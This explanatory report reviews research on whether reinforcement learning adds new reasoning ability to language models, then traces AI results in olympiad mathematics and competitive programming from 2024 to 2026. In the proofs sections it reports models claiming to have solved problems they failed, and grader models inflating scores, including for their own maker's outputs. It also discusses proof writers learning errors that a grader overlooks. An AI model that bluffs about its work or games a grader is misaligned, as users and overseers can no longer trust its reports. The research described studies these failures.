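Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that the training adds nothing new, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. For mathematics, the starting models were mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 billion. The six sets of math problems ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME, with up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger sets and 1,024 on the AIME. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, using starting models that already had some training to follow instructions.

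The trained models always scored higher at k = 1. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

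Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as the training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but hardly improved on new ones, and most of the drop in pass@256 occurred. Much of the narrowing may therefore be due to training for too long on too few problems.

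The same experiments weaken the claim that base models overtake trained ones. Six algorithms were each used to train the base model for 150 steps. At pass@256, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model on the 821 test problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. It is safer to say that base models catch up, which still supports the view that training draws out ability. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to about 75% while pass@256 rose by at most 1.2 points from 96.2%, although such a high starting score left little room for a larger gain.

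One comparison shows that the test can detect new ability. DeepSeek had trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on chains of thought written by the much stronger R1, a method called distillation. This version beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger model, but that in reinforcement learning it learns only from its own attempts. Almost any attempt that is very different from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps reinforcing familiar approaches.

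### Lucky answers and longer training

Pass@k counts an answer as correct however the model reached it, so blind guessing on the AIME would score about 64% at pass@1,024. Base models guess better than that because their guesses are at least plausible.

Yue and colleagues knew that models could guess some answers, so they removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the curves still looked similar. They also read the base model's chains of thought for the seven AIME problems it had solved with an accuracy below 5%. They set one problem aside as ambiguous and found at least one chain of thought with a sound solution for five of the other six. This is good evidence that the base model was doing more than guessing, but it covers only six problems.

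Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to check the reasoning at scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They defined CoT-Pass@K, which uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model graded each chain of thought several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves.

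The base model again caught up when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on easier sets, and the trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which has many free-form answers, whereas the DAPO training data had only whole-number ones.

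The grader is the weak point. It is a small model that sometimes gave different verdicts on the same chain of thought. Because it was trained on R1's output, it may also have favored solutions in the style of a reasoning model. Repeated grading reduces random errors but wouldn't remove that bias.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer alone should improve the reasoning. Say that a sound chain of thought gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time, and that one chain in five is sound. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.439. Under GRPO, the average advantages are then

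sound chains: (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.439 = +1.46

flawed chains: (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.439 = −0.36

Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common whenever sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But this argument holds only if the model already writes some sound chains of reasoning before training, so both sides of the dispute can accept it.

A different reply is that the training in these experiments was too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* attributes the earlier results to researchers training on a single field, such as mathematics, and stopping before any real exploration could happen. Wen and colleagues add that *ProRL* acknowledges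 some loss at pass@k. So with longer training, the same model may gain some solutions and lose others.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the verifier with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
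|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: the program gave rewards at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must come from something the model could already do. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

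Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 61% of these solutions right, compared with 28% of those in words alone. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to above 90%. The researchers got much of the same benefit without training by forcing every solution to begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1's score by more than 21 points.

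When rewards are random, the average advantage of every token is zero, so the updates should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of existing habits to the clipping in GRPO. Random updates cancel while a token's probability stays between the clipping bounds. Past either bound, clipping blocks only the updates that would move the probability further away, so the remaining updates push it back. A token that starts at 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed back in either direction. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper bound of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it upward. Tokens that the model already favours therefore slowly become more likely. In runs without clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance.

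Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Qwen also completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems word for word, but none of the 2025 problems. If the model has memorized solutions, random updates that strengthen its most likely tokens will help it recite them.

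To test this, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized. The answers were often long decimals, so the researchers gave partial credit for being close. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers ruined its performance. Qwen trained with correct rewards also beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, so here the training did more than make the model's better attempts more common. But beating the best of 16 attempts is much easier than beating the best of 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used.

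The habit of writing code and the memorized answers may both contribute to the gains. Shao and colleagues' own results fit memorization fairly well, because on the 2025 AIME random and other faulty rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards, adds a third possible explanation from researchers who calculate that the clipping effect is too weak to matter and report gains in strong models outside the Qwen family. The survey leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are so sensitive to the format of a question that changing the prompt alone shifts the starting score, which can make the measured gain misleading.

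Memorization also complicates the case that base models catch up. Most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics results come from Qwen2.5 on benchmarks that include MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. If a base model has read the solution to a problem, it will probably produce it somewhere in a thousand attempts, and pass@k will then make it look as if the training added nothing. Memorization is less of a problem for their programming results, because the main benchmark used problems from August 2024 onwards. Lucky guesses also matter less there, because a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

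### Controlled experiments

Nobody can be sure what is in the trillions of words of text used to pretrain an ordinary language model. Several studies in 2026 avoided this problem by building small models and controlling all of their training.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a puzzle in which strings of letters are shortened by replacement rules. A rule might allow dff to be replaced with b, for example. They pretrained a model from scratch on chains of single replacements, then gave it long strings to reduce to one target letter and rewarded it only for ending on the right letter. The model could write at most 256 tokens. Solving the harder puzzles one replacement at a time would take more than that, so the model needed shortcuts that had never appeared in its training text.

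The pretrained model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved such puzzles reliably within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step and see what had changed. For roughly the first 5,000 iterations, training mainly strengthened single replacements. The model then began to merge replacements into one step. For example, if ae becomes c and bc becomes a, it could go straight from bae to a, skipping bc. By about iteration 12,500, merged steps outnumbered single ones, and by the end the model was mostly reusing merged steps it had found earlier.

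Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model only on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because successful attempts can contain invalid steps, which the model learns to copy. GRPO also trains the model on failed attempts, which makes such steps less likely.

They found a similar result in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits in ways that its starting version rarely managed in 1,024 attempts. So reinforcement learning can produce solutions that are, for practical purposes, new. Still, the model made these solutions by combining steps it had learned in pretraining, and this combining depended on the kind of pretraining it had received. Most of the training puzzles were also easy enough to solve one step at a time, which gave the model some successes to start from.

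Some of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct decisions, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for a researcher to see it. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each decision to 97%, the model will solve the problem more than half the time. People could correctly say either that the base model had every piece of the solution or that it couldn't solve the problem.

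The more useful experiments for explaining how quickly models crossed the human range vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with chess and checked the result with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Models with longer pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached a higher level after it. Years of work on base models would therefore have sped up the gains from reinforcement learning, even if reinforcement learning also added some ability of its own. However, a base model's score only imperfectly predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) varied the data a model saw before reinforcement learning, and in one comparison the model with the best starting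 score did not finish best.

Other results from small models mostly favour the view that training draws out existing ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's output on patterns learned in pretraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. Before that training, the model could still solve all of them within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught it to format its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

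### The strongest models

For open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, given the fairly short training that university groups can afford, most of the gain in pass@1 probably comes from reliably solving problems that the base model solved only occasionally. There is also decent evidence that longer training can do more than this if it includes problems easy enough for the model to start learning from. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes whether training adds new abilities as debated, and notes that base models already backtrack and check their work to some extent.

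The answer is much less clear for the models that win contests. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of this training has kept most studies to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. Yue and colleagues' own training lasted 450 steps, compared with more than 8,000 for R1-Zero. A larger base model should have more ability for training to draw out, but a longer run also gives the model more time to build new combinations, so it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

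OpenAI and its main rivals don't release the base models behind their best systems, so outsiders can't sample them a thousand times on a new olympiad paper. Even with access, testing them on proofs would be expensive, since somebody would have to grade every attempt. The companies could run the test themselves, and the results would be a useful early warning, because the next reasoning model may solve every time a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. Without such figures, a crossing time based on single attempts measures how long the visible change took, and the underlying ability may have been growing for years longer.

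## Olympiad mathematics, from 2024 to perfect scores in 2026

The models' progress in mathematics is easy to follow because companies moved to harder tests whenever the old ones became too easy. The MATH problems, used in many training experiments, date from 2021. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compiled them, found that the best language model they tried solved 6.9%. Among the few people they also tested, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 90%. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific text, reached 50.3% in 2022 by majority voting. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-4o and 94.8% for o1, with one attempt per problem.

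Scores above 90% leave little room to tell models apart, so the AIME became the usual test. On the AIME, o1 also did far better in single attempts than GPT-4o did by voting over 64 attempts. In a thread that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that companies were still reporting results on grade-school word problems in 2024, and that within about a year models had saturated MATH and then the AIME. In a statement that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces, his colleague Alexander Wei estimated that top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a grade-school problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem, 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

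### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

IMO problems require proofs, which a program cannot check by comparing them with a stored number. In 2024 Google DeepMind got around this by having its AlphaProof system write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. This check is as exact as matching answers on the AIME, and much stricter, because a lucky guess cannot pass.

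AlphaProof, which DeepMind described fully in *Nature* in November 2025, treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements the system still has to prove. A neural network suggests moves, such as starting an induction on n or substituting a particular value for x. Lean either rejects the move or returns the new position, and an empty list means the proof is complete. A search program explores many sequences of moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, and the network then trains on what the search found.

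Mathematicians have written few olympiad problems in Lean, so the researchers had a language model translate ordinary problems into millions of formal statements. Many translations change the meaning of the problem, but AlphaProof can still train on them by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and Lean checks the result either way. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also generated large numbers of variants of each one and continued training on those before returning to the original.

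AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The systems worked under much easier conditions than students do. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged a year later. According to the company's original announcement, which Willison quotes, the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The 28 points therefore show that a machine could find proofs of this difficulty in 2024, but not that it could have won a silver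 medal under the contest's rules.

### Right answers and bad proofs

Reasoning models improved quickly on contests that ask only for a number, but past contests were no longer a fair test. *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new contests soon after the problems appear, found strong signs that leading models had already seen the 2024 AIME problems. It gave each model four attempts at each problem on the 2025 AIME and averaged the scores, with no voting among answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91.7% and its o3 scored 89.2%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants.

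OpenAI released both models two months after that exam, so its problems might have been in their training data too. The Stanford Math Tournament of April 2025 gives a cleaner comparison because, as *MathArena* notes, its problems came out well after the models. o4-mini scored 88.7% on it, and the top 1% of humans scored 77.0%. Running o4-mini once through a contest cost about $2 on average.

None of this showed whether the models could prove anything. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which American pupils qualify partly through the AIME. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, with four attempts per problem. The four graders had each been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently,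 out of 7 as at the IMO. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own from solutions they had checked. They practised on three problems from the year before.

Of the six models in the first round, DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 2.0 points out of 42. The researchers later added five more. xAI's Grok 3 also got 2.0, but the other four scored higher, with o4-mini at 8.0, o3 at 9.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10.3 and DeepSeek's May update of R1 at 12.6. These later results are weaker evidence because the graders knew they were marking late entries, and three of the four higher-scoring models came out after the problems were public. The four earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the easiest two.

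The gap between answers and proofs is clearest for models that took both tests.

| Model | AIME 2025 (answers) | USAMO 2025 (proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 19% |
| o3 | 89.2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January version | 70.0% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.2% | 4% |

The USAMO is also a harder contest, which helps explain the lower scores, but the kinds of mistakes suggest that training contributed too. Many solutions checked a pattern on small cases and then asserted that it always held, which often works for finding a numerical answer but does not prove a theorem. Others called the crucial step trivial. Problem 5 asked for every k that makes a certain expression a whole number for all n. QwQ, a model from Alibaba, correctly found that every even k works, but then gave only the number 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute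 this to training in which a program looks for the answer in a box.

Students who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but nearly every failed attempt by a model ended with a claim to have solved the problem. The exceptions were two attempts by o3. Most models also tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts, which fits the worry that reinforcement learning makes attempts more alike.

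Another model could grade the proofs to supply the reward, but only if its marks were accurate. Petrov and colleagues tested three models as graders, giving each a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the human graders had given 0.9. Claude 3.7 also marked far too high. o4-mini came closer to the human marks overall, but it gave solutions from OpenAI's models 41% more points than expected from its marks for other companies' models. A model trained with graders like these could raise its reward by learning to write confident, wrong proofs.

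### IMO 2025

Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a language model that had scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, exactly the gold cutoff. Both models wrote full proofs of problems 1 to 5 in ordinary English and failed problem 6. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports 67 gold medallists among 630 contestants, and five people had perfect scores.

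The formal conditions were close to a student's. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI did not enter officially, and it recruited three former IMO medallists who marked each proof and had to agree. Google's version of Gemini Deep Think also worked directly from the official wording and within the time limit. Under an arrangement with Google, the organisers' graders marked its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points.

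Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician can judge them. Outsiders have only the companies' word for the rest of the claims. Dolinar warned, in AFP's report in the Himalaya Times (2025), that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

OpenAI disclosed very little about its method. Its researchers asserted that the model was not built for the IMO, that it used new general-purpose reinforcement learning techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, and that it could think for hours, but they did not explain the techniques. The Decoder reported criticism that the company had revealed nothing about the architecture, the training data or the cost. Google was somewhat more open. It described a mode in which the model explores several lines of thought in parallel, and acknowledged giving the model extra thinking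 time, a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about olympiad questions. But it did not disclose the amount of computation or the details of the training.

Prompts matter here because a small hint can make a hard problem easy. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by one of the people who settle contestants' marks, gives the example of problem 4, where a prompt containing the number 6 would count as cheating because the number is part of the answer. The coordinator also explains that a clean, standard proof is quick to mark, while a messy one with a gap requires judging how serious the gap is. That is some reason to trust Google's official marks more than OpenAI's private ones, particularly as OpenAI's proofs were in an odd, clipped style. Still, nobody seems to have found a serious error in either set, and the two systems solved the same five problems.

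The score is harder to interpret as a measure of ability, because the 2025 paper had an unusual mix of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 50 is near the top. Chen rated five of the six problems 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. Problem 6, about covering a 2025 × 2025 grid with rectangular tiles, received a 50, a rating he has given to only two other IMO problems in that period. A system that reliably solves medium problems gets 35 points on such a paper, and so does one that can solve nearly everything except the hardest problems. Epoch AI therefore interprets the result as a gain in reliability rather than a new capability.

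That seems a fair reading of the paper, but earlier models had lacked reliability. The models available to the public in July 2025 scored under 40% on the same six problems, according to *MathArena*. The companies' unreleased systems were therefore well ahead of anything outsiders could test, and the date AI reached gold-medal level depends on whether unreleased systems count.

### Training against a grader

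*DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, presents a method for rewarding proofs written in ordinary language. The method trains the grader as carefully as the proof writer, and trains another model to check the grader.

Human experts first scored proofs written by earlier models, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with small errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then score it, and its reward depended on how close its score was to the experts' score. A grader that gave a bad proof 0 could therefore get full reward even if it had made up the faults on its list. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model to judge whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score, and added that model's verdict to the grader's reward.

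The grader's score then became the reward for the proof writer. The writer also had to mark its own proof in the same format, and about a quarter of its reward depended on marking it accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the writer fails to find a proof, it earns nothing for presenting the attempt as correct, but about 0.24 for giving it a 0 and properly explaining the fault. Admitting failure therefore earns more than bluffing, whereas under an answer-only reward a bluff carries no penalty and sometimes succeeds.

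As the writer improves, it produces proofs whose faults the grader misses. At first, people marked these harder cases. Later, DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times, used the checking model to throw out invented faults, and used the result as a label for further training. By the last two rounds, this procedure had replaced the human markers. When answering a problem, the system uses the same grader to sort through many candidate proofs and revise the promising ones.

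DeepSeek reported that the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. Both exams had been public for months, so memorization is possible, and both scores took a great deal of computation per problem. Results on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems that Google researchers compiled, still suggest a real gain. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, which collects scores from several sources, lists 61.9% on the advanced part for DeepSeek's model, 65.7% for the Gemini system that had won gold, and 28.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. DeepSeek also released its model for anyone to download, which neither Google nor OpenAI had done with theirs.

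A grading model is still a weaker verifier than Lean. Lean never accepts an invalid step, but it requires the problem and the proof to be in formal language. A trained grader can read any proof, but a proof writer that trains against it for long enough may learn to write errors that the grader overlooks. The check on the grader does not remove this risk, because the checker reviews only the faults that the grader has listed, not those it missed.

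Scores on new contests kept rising. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that by February 2026 a later version of Deep Think had scored up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, with the score rising as the model used more computation per answer. On the 2026 USAMO, held in March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 points out of 42, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The best model in the first round of the previous year's test had scored 2 points. MathArena graded the solutions both years, but relied more on automation in 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that MathArena's researchers wrote a detailed marking scheme, had a jury of models apply it, and then reviewed every solution by hand.

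### IMO 2026

Contestants sat the 2026 olympiad papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Seven of the 666 got full marks, and the gold cutoff was 29 points.

On 22 July two Chinese companies announced perfect scores: Huawei for a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, for a model called dots-note-3.0. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that its rules prohibited any human intervention and that the organisers graded its solutions. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was the smallest of a family of three and that the company said it would release the model openly.

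The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) also describes both scores as the result of official grading, but none of the three articles quotes an organiser confirming them, whereas Dolinar had confirmed Google's score in 2025. The announcements are probably true, because the organisers certainly graded at least one company's entry in 2026 and could easily have denied a false claim about their marks.

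That other entry was NVIDIA's, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) documents it in far more detail. The Nemotron system scored 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. It searched for many candidate proofs at once and generated about 707 million tokens. It settled on its four correct proofs within 76 minutes and on the other two within 100.

NVIDIA also used two sets of models to grade the work: the verifier that guided the search and a separate jury. Both matched the official grades on the four solved problems but gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6. Even in 2026, with several models voting, machine graders were least reliable on the hardest problems, which separate a gold medal from a perfect score.

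This matters for the many other perfect scores announced that summer, because most of them depend on machine graders. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems to four systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul reported that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. These were private tests and are not equivalent to officially marked entries.

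*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-assistant company Cline, gives a rough idea of how much these scores can vary between tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 points in Das's test but only 35 in Cline's, even though Cline took the best of several attempts at each problem. Differences in the prompts, the surrounding software and the graders could explain the gap.

Anthropic's own result for Claude Opus 5 is better evidence. The model had no tools and wrote four separate solutions to each problem, with a limit of 256,000 tokens of output. One attempt reached the limit, so Anthropic repeated it with a lower reasoning effort setting. Three models graded all 24 solutions and had to agree. Two were also Claude models, so a bias like the one Petrov and colleagues found in o4-mini would be a concern. But human experts also marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had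 chosen before they saw any, and gave all six full marks. This is a stricter test than grading the best of several attempts, although Anthropic selected and presumably paid the experts, who were not the official graders.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) adds an outside test with harsher marking, in which five models attempted the six problems and received 7 points for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. A strong model that had not written the proof audited it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, solved all six problems both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the researchers' software for running models on long tasks. None of the weaker models solved problem 3 in any of eighteen runs.

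Some models' scores depended heavily on the software around them. GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's agent, well below the gold cutoff, and 32.0 in AutoFyn, above it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points. AutoFyn is the researchers' own software, so they have an interest in showing that it helps, but they graded both sets of runs by the same rules, and only after the runs had finished.

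The combined evidence that several AI systems could produce six correct proofs at the 2026 IMO is strong, although each individual result can be disputed. Six correct proofs put them level with the seven best contestants, whom they cannot outscore because 42 points is the maximum.

### What an attempt costs

The price of an attempt at an olympiad paper has varied enormously, and more expensive attempts have not always scored higher. The 2025 prices below are Petrov and colleagues' totals divided by four, the number of runs. The 2026 prices and scores come from Cline.

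| Model | Contest | Points out of 42 | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | USAMO 2025 | 1.2 | $57 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | USAMO 2025 | 12.6 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IMO 2026 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | IMO 2026 | 41 | $17.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | IMO 2026 | 30 | $0.12 |

The 12-cent gold medal in the last row is doubtful. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, but the price covers only one run. The graders were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro to settle disagreements. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 3 points on problem 3 and 2 on problem 6, the two problems on which NVIDIA's machine graders had given too many points. If official graders had given it one point on each, as they gave Nemotron, it would have scored 27, below the gold cutoff.

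Cline's selection method is also closer to pass@k than to a contest. It kept the attempts that the graders had marked highest, whereas NVIDIA's Nemotron had to choose one proof per problem before any official grader saw it. Choosing without those marks is expensive. Nemotron used 1,464 hours of processor time to find its six proofs, which would cost roughly $3,000 at the rental price of about $2 an hour implied by DeepSeek's estimate for R1-Zero. Both systems scored 30 points.

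Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of hiring a former gold medallist for long enough to train for and sit an olympiad. The median contestant in Shanghai scored 16, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, the weakest of the eight models Cline tested. Qwen 3.6 is small enough to run on a good home computer, and its best run cost 23 cents.

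## Competitive programming, from 2024 to wins over the best humans in 2026

Programming contest scores are less open to dispute than scores for olympiad proofs, because a computer marks the programs. People argue instead about how a system arrived at the program it submitted. A company can have a model write thousands of programs for one problem and submit only a few, using far more hardware than any contestant has.

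### AlphaCode

DeepMind took this approach to an extreme in 2022, before reasoning models existed. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe AlphaCode, a model trained on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems. It wrote up to a million programs for each new problem, without a chain of thought. AlphaCode ran these programs on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. It then grouped the rest by their behavior, to avoid wasting several submissions on the same idea, and submitted at most 10.

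AlphaCode finished slightly below the middle of the field on average in simulations of 10 Codeforces rounds, each with more than 5,000 entrants. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, higher than the ratings of 72% of people who had entered a round in the previous six months. They suspect the results differ because strong contestants enter more often, which makes the field in a typical round stronger than active users as a whole.

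AlphaCode 2 (2023) used better models and a learned way of ranking candidate programs. It solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile. So language models were good contestants by 2023, if they could write an enormous number of programs for every problem.

### OpenAI's Codeforces simulations

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rates a series of models on Codeforces rounds held after their training data ended. OpenAI built the o1-ioi system in the table for the IOI by giving o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming.

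| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1-preview has almost the same rating as AlphaCode, and OpenAI mentions no mass sampling for it. However, its percentile is ten points lower than AlphaCode's, so the two companies must have compared their systems with different groups of people. Ratings are somewhat safer than percentiles for comparisons across years.

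By the Elo formula, the 1,916-point gap between GPT-4o and the early o3 means that GPT-4o should finish ahead in about one round in 62,000. That figure is unreliable because OpenAI estimated each rating from results against people in only a dozen rounds, too few to show how often such a rare upset would happen. The formula is easy to check for gaps of a few hundred points, where the weaker player wins fairly often, but for a gap of nearly 2,000 points the odds depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve it assumes. OpenAI also tested the two models under different conditions, letting o3 write 1,162 programs per problem and using a learned scoring function to choose which to submit.

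This selection made little difference for most problems that o3 solved, because most of its programs were correct. It mattered a great deal for one problem rated 2300, where only 6 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct program about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

Two other choices in the simulations affected the ratings in opposite directions. OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of 10 submissions passed the full tests, which probably helped the models slightly, because people see only preliminary test results during a round. Codeforces also rewards speed, and a model can work on every problem at once, but OpenAI removed most of that advantage by giving o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI calculates that o3's real solving times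 would have given it a higher rating.

Even so, o3 performed well below the best humans. OpenAI estimated that it would rank among the top 200 active participants. It solved only 3 of the 22 problems rated above 3000. The best contestants solved more than 85% of all the problems in the rounds they entered.

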